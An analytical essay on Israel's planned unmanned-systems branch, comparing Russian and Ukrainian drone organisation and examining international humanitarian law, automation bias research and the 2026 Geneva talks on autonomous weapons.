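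The Russian crews were effective. Ukrainian infantry near Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine, had to withdraw from positions that drone strikes had made impossible to supply, Militarnyi reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits elite units like Rubicon with helping Russia narrow Ukraine's lead in drones during 2025. This is evidence against the warning that centralization would make Russian drones less effective, at least in the short term. But the same units did not produce a breakthrough that autumn.

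Rubicon ran into problems as it grew from 1,450 people in the spring of 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. It lowered its recruitment standards. When its commander moved to a new drone brigade, about 600 specialists went too, and the brigade now competes with Rubicon for staff. Rubicon also kept taking specialists from frontline brigades, a mistake Ukraine had already made with its large drone units. If a center takes the two best pilots from each of 50 battalions, it gains 100 excellent pilots, but all 50 battalions become less able to see the enemy.

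A central organization can also be easier to attack. Sokolov (2026) argues in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* that Ukraine has exploited this weakness by using precision strikes and letting its own units adapt separately.

Russia's most useful idea for coordinating its crews was to divide the battlefield by depth. In the summer of 2025 one Russian army, which held 32 km of the front, tried this arrangement:

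| Distance beyond Ukraine's front line | Division of the area | Who attacked there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 km | 10 sectors | 165 people |
| 5 to 10 km | 8 sectors | 293 people, mostly from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units |
| More than 10 km | No fixed sectors at first | Rubicon |

The system let crews from different organizations work on the same front without going after the same target. Other Russian armies copied it, and Ukrainian units facing one of them said it worked. But when Russia's Center group of forces expanded the system, it left out the naval infantry fighting in its area.

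### How well the comparison fits Israel

Israelis have drawn lessons from Ukraine, though not always about how to organize forces. Alon Lifshitz wrote in The Jerusalem Post that Ukraine had shown how a smaller, outgunned force could use autonomous systems decisively, and that the question now was how fast a country could field them. This is an argument for buying more of these systems, but it doesn't establish which part of the military should be in charge of them.

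Israel's fronts are much smaller than Ukraine's, which is more than 1,000 km long, and a drone crew could drive from the Gaza border to the Lebanese border in about three hours. The IDF could therefore keep a few specialist teams in a central branch and send them where they are needed, instead of building a drone brigade for each region. But a squad that needs to see around a corner within a minute can't wait for a team to arrive, so small drones for searching buildings should stay with the battalions.

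Israel's air force is another large difference from Ukraine. Ukraine's drone branch attacks bridges and air defenses far behind the front partly because Ukrainian pilots can't fly there safely. Israel has used crewed aircraft and large drones for distant strikes, and its air force already has the bases, planners and intelligence for them. Giving the new branch long-range strikes too would create the rivalry that critics of separate drone forces worry about, with little obvious benefit.

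Israel also needs a different kind of force because it faces different enemies. One Russian group of forces had about 1,700 drone crews in the autumn of 2025, while the IDF believes that Hezbollah has only about 100 skilled operators. Israel can match that without a branch of 100,000 people, but it needs to keep up when Hezbollah changes its drones and to retain lessons between wars, when reservists go home. A small branch responsible for training and doctrine could do both.

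Recruiting the way Rubicon does would be especially risky for Israel, whose combat units are already short of soldiers. If the branch fills its posts with the best drone pilots from infantry battalions, it could weaken the units it is supposed to help. The IDF has decided to place its new reconnaissance-strike battalions inside the Golani and Nahal brigades, which is closer to the Ukrainian Ground Forces' approach and reduces this risk.

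Russia is putting its unmanned attack boats into units of its existing fleets, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. Unmanned boats still need a harbor, mechanics and someone who knows where friendly ships are, so the Israeli navy would be the natural place for them, even if the branch chose their software.

Neither country offers a good test of combining robots and AI in one branch. Rubicon comes closest, because its research departments include groups for AI and computer vision. By 2026, though, the center was struggling to find enough pilots, and there were proposals to shrink or abolish its research block. Israeli research has some protection against this because the Defense Ministry's Administration funds it outside the military chain of command, so a branch commander who needs pilots can't take them from the Administration's engineers.

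## Human control and international law

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to the branch's robots as they do to a soldier with a rifle. They don't ban autonomous weapons as such, and no treaty requires a person to approve every shot, but they require commanders to make certain judgments before and during an attack. The legal argument over these weapons is mostly about whether a commander can make those judgments before the machine has found its target.

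### The rules for any strike

Under the rule of distinction, a commander may attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian objects. A commander who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must assume that they are.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The phrase comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions.

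Precautions are the practical steps for following the other two rules. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. Anyone who can stop the attack must do so if the target turns out to be civilian.

Israel has not joined the protocol, but it accepts these basic rules as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. In December 2006, its Supreme Court applied them to targeted killings. The court required well-founded information about the target's identity and activities, and ruled out killing if soldiers could use a less harmful means such as arrest. The ruling binds the IDF directly, so it may constrain the branch more than anything diplomats have agreed in Geneva.

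The law sets no numerical threshold for how sure a commander must be that a person is a fighter, or for how many civilian deaths are acceptable in an attack on a rocket launcher.

### An independent mission, step by step

Suppose the branch sends six armed drones to spend two hours searching a valley in southern Lebanon for rocket launchers. Zamir's phrase "independent missions" would cover this whether people or software flew the drones. The table compares a mission in which a person approves each attack with one in which the software chooses its own targets. The IDF has published no procedure for missions like this, so the human roles in the table are inferred from its general procedure for strikes.

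| Moment | Judgment the law requires | If a person approves each attack | If the software chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Are launchers lawful targets? Who lives nearby? Would another weapon do less harm? | The commander, with intelligence officers and lawyers | The same people, for attacks on targets nobody has seen yet |
| Identification | Is this object a launcher? | The operator, from video | The software |
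| Decision to fire | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | An officer with authority to order strikes | The commander's estimate from before the launch |
| Final approach | Has anything changed? | The operator, if the link still works | The software, if its makers gave it the ability to abort |
| Afterwards | What did the drone hit, and did anyone break the law? | The commander | The commander |

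Proportionality is the hardest judgment to move to the planning stage. Software could count the people near a launcher, though it might miss those indoors. It would have much more trouble judging the military advantage of striking it, which could be large if the launcher is about to fire at a town and close to zero if Hezbollah abandoned it a week earlier.

A commander can make the judgment easier by narrowing the mission. If six drones may attack only launchers, in one uninhabited valley, for two hours, the commander can expect few surprises. Allowing the same drones to attack "military vehicles" anywhere in southern Lebanon for a week would require the commander to guess at hundreds of situations in advance.

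### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A state's lawyers can reject a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific target, or approve another with limits, such as use only away from towns. Their review covers the weapon itself and does not authorize any particular strike.

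Israel is not a party to the protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it as a treaty obligation. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires such reviews. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Israel listed "legal reviews" among the steps that states should take to keep military AI within the law. It also recommended that senior officials oversee AI with serious consequences, and that AI operate within a responsible human chain of command.

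Israel presented these principles as ones that many states seem to share, not as a description of its own procedure. It did not say who reviews an Israeli weapon, whether the reviewer can block it, or whether a software update triggers a new review.

Software updates can change what a weapon attacks. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that recognizes tanks, and engineers later retrain it to recognize pickup trucks. The airframe and warhead are the same, but the chance of killing a civilian is much higher. The Defense Ministry has sent updates to weapons at the front within days, which would leave lawyers little time to examine them.

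The quality of a review also depends on the tests behind it. In the UN talks on 2 September 2026, Mexico argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript.

### The IDF's policy on human judgment

In June 2026, after the revelations about its Hermes drones, the IDF said publicly that AI is only an aid and that a person must assess each strike. It tied this assessment to international law but cited no particular rule, according to Kikar HaShabbat.

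Israel's diplomats told the UN in 2024 that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons. The IDF can still require human approval, because an army can set itself stricter rules than the law does. But if human approval is mainly a policy, the IDF could relax it without breaking a treaty. It might want to if jamming kept cutting the links between armed drones and their operators.

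The IDF does not appear to have published any rule for the branch on the autonomous use of force. None of the reports of Zamir's announcement mentions one. A classified rule may exist, or the branch may follow the IDF's general orders on opening fire.

The Israeli military could publish such a rule without giving away tactics. The United States, which also resists a treaty on autonomous weapons, published a Pentagon directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons. "Appropriate" is vague, but outsiders can at least see which officials must give approval.

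A useful Israeli rule would specify the rank that can authorize a mission in which software chooses targets, and the kinds of target it may choose. It would also need to cover the loss of the communications link between an operator and an unmanned system.

### Automation bias

The IDF's policy protects civilians only if the person who approves a strike is willing and able to reject the software's advice. Psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias.

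In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer that warned them about problems and some without. The computer was usually right, but it sometimes failed to give a warning. When it failed, students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems, even though their instruments showed them. Students without the computer missed about 3% of the same problems.

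Experts are vulnerable to automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
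| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a drone operator's job. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one again without its mark, decided whether it showed an enemy or civilians, and heard a robot's opinion before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

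None of these studies tested trained targeting officers in a war. Officers may be more skeptical than students and, unlike the participants, can ask for more intelligence. But they may also be exhausted, frightened for the soldiers they support, or under orders to work faster.

Automation bias could lead a person who approves many proposals quickly to miss many errors. Suppose software proposes 200 targets in a day and 20 are wrong. An officer who rejects 20% of the wrong ones, as the least experienced radiologists in effect did, would approve 16 of them. One who rejects 46% would still approve about 11. These rates come from breast scans and are not a forecast for targeting, but they show why the number of human approvals is a poor measure of human control. If each approval takes only 20 seconds, as officers said of Lavender's suggestions, there is little time to find evidence that the machine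 is wrong.

Skitka's result suggests a separate danger, that an operator whose software highlights weapons in a video may stop looking for anything it does not highlight, including a child in the next room.

A common suggestion is to have people write down their own judgment before they see the software's. This may help, but Holbrook's participants committed themselves first and still changed their answers. A better check would be to slip proposals known to be wrong into operators' training and count how many they reject. If an operator rejects 19 of 20 wrong proposals when reviewing ten proposals an hour but only 8 of 20 when reviewing sixty, the branch would know that sixty an hour is too many.

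A person who catches only a quarter of the mistakes still prevents some deaths, although supporters of autonomy could argue that such a weak check is not worth the delay. An officer who approves a strike can also explain the decision to an investigator afterwards, which is harder if the decision came from software and nobody questioned it.

### What 128 states agreed in September

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Israel is a party to the treaty. Since 2024, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had been drafting "elements of an instrument", or material for a possible agreement.

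On 10 September 2026 SecurityLab reported that 128 countries had agreed on these elements. The treaty has 128 parties, and the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, which means that no party present objected, not that every party voted for the text. The text is not binding.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the elements four days later. They cover a definition of these weapons, the laws that apply to them, human control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Delegates at the same meeting described what the group had cut to reach consensus:

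| Subject | What the group kept | What it cut |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | Control and human judgment, to ensure that attacks comply with the law | Human authorization of major changes to a machine's mission or targets |
| Predictability | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects | Explicit references to reliability, predictability and traceability |
| Legal reviews | Reviews of weapons | New reviews after a system is modified |
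| Prohibitions | General references to existing law | A clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit |

The cuts are relevant to a branch that buys software. For example, a drone looking for launchers might learn that a certain kind of truck supplies them and start attacking those trucks. The provision on major changes would have required a person to approve the new target first.

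Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to keep its language about predictable, reliable and traceable systems. It also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". Delegates settled on "control and human judgment", which leaves the nature of the control less clear.

Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had already removed one paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty. He thought the softer "should" might weaken duties that states already have, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript.

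The definition may be the most useful result. An earlier draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The United Nations transcript of 4 September records in den Bosch saying, before the final adoption, that the group understood its newer wording to refer to what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do.

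He also distinguished between choosing targets and describing a category of target. An officer who picks out a particular formation for drones to attack has selected the targets. If the officer instead tells the drones to attack any rocket launcher they find, the software selects the targets.

Under this reading, a drone that can choose its own targets would probably count as an autonomous weapon even if the army using it currently has a person approve each shot. The IDF's policy of keeping a human in the loop would therefore not change how such a drone is classified.

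Turkey, which like Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, joined the consensus but conceded little. It said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. It also said the group's work should not become a step toward a binding agreement.

### The review conference in November

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday. It did not authorize negotiations on a binding treaty, because the United States, Russia and other major military powers opposed them and every decision needed consensus, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

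The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group now has to draft the instrument itself instead of its elements. But a state that opposes a treaty can take part for two years and still block it at the end. The outcome is also close to the United States' September recommendation of a mandate of several years with more time for technical work.

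The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the decision a diluted mandate.

The campaigners' counts of their supporters measure different things:

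- In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the treaty.
- In early September, Brazil read a joint statement for 47 states that wanted the group's outcome to be the basis for negotiations. Algeria made a similar statement for the treaty's African parties.
- In November, the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the highest figure. JURIST describes these states as "supporting or open to" a binding agreement, which is a weaker claim.

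Even 98 states would be about three-quarters of the treaty's members, but under the consensus rule a single objection could stop them. They could negotiate elsewhere, as countries did when they banned antipersonnel mines in 1997. Singapore pointed out in September that this risks producing a treaty that the states building the weapons don't join.

The branch will probably write its first doctrine at least two years before any new international agreement, and such an agreement may never apply to it.

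### Israel's position and votes

In its 2024 submission to the UN, its fullest statement on the subject, Israel argued that existing law "provides a sufficient legal framework" for any future use of these weapons. It wrote that human control "is not an end in and of itself" but could help a state follow the law in some circumstances. It treated human control, predictability and reliability as practical matters, not rules of war.

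Israel also wanted talks to stay within the CCW, where it can block a decision, and opposed parallel initiatives. It asked states to keep the talks limited to "lethal" autonomous weapons, which would leave out systems that jam, disable or destroy equipment without killing anyone.

Israel seems willing to support broad principles for military AI, but more reluctant when the subject is weapons that choose targets. It was one of eight states that abstained in November 2023, when a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. In December 2024 it voted for a resolution on military AI in general. It has also endorsed a non-binding, American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

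According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Israel welcomed the expert group's report on 7 September 2026 as a "significant milestone" and stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of the group's recommendations. Israel's delegate repeated this position on 8 September, the day Zamir announced the branch in Haifa.

The November conference decided by consensus, so there was no Israeli vote. JURIST names the United States and Russia as opponents of a treaty mandate but doesn't mention Israel.

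### Binding limits or existing law?

In August, the ICRC (2026) recommended two limits that would directly affect the branch. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and artillery. They could not attack a house that fighters are shooting from, because the house is a lawful target only because of how the fighters are using it.

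The best argument for these limits is that they fit what software does well. A tank looks the same whatever its crew intends, but whether a man is a lawful target can depend on whether he is surrendering, too badly wounded to fight, or a farmer with a rifle, and a camera may not show the difference. The ban would also be fairly easy to write into orders.

Even under the ICRC's proposed limits, a commander would still have to weigh the harm to children when a tank is parked beside a school. The limits would also restrict Israel more than some other armies, because it mostly fights groups with few tanks, whose members move on foot and operate from houses. They would rule out autonomous attacks on most of Israel's usual targets. This gives Israel a strong reason to resist the limits, but attacks on these targets are also where a software mistake would be most likely to kill civilians.

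Israel's strongest legal argument is that existing rules already cover every attack. A commander who sends out a drone that cannot tell fighters from civilians breaks the law even without a new treaty. Russia made a similar argument in September, but went further than Israel's 2024 submission by calling human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law. It wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

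The existing rules, however, are too general for an engineer to know from them what to build. Two armies could both promise to obey the rule on distinction while one lets its drones choose targets for ten minutes and the other for ten days. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't estimate the civilian harm, so obeying the rule on proportionality requires predictability, even though Israel is right that the treaties contain no separate rule by that name. Brazil made a related point in September, when it criticized the group for weakening what it considers an existing prohibition.

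Israel also claims that autonomous weapons could help armies obey the law and spare civilians. The claim has some merit, because a small drone can wait and strike precisely, as supporters of unmanned systems point out, and software doesn't panic or seek revenge.

But most of these advantages come from the weapons being small, precise and unmanned, so a drone under human control has them too. Justifying letting software choose the target requires evidence that it identifies people at least as well as trained operators do in the same conditions. Israel offered no such data in its submission. A precise weapon will still kill the wrong person if the software misidentifies the target.

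A fair test would give operators and software the same recordings from past missions, including cases where investigators later identified the people. If the software wrongly marked 2% of the civilians as fighters and the operators 6%, Israel would have a serious argument against requiring human approval in every case. The IDF has the recordings to run such a test but does not appear to have published one.
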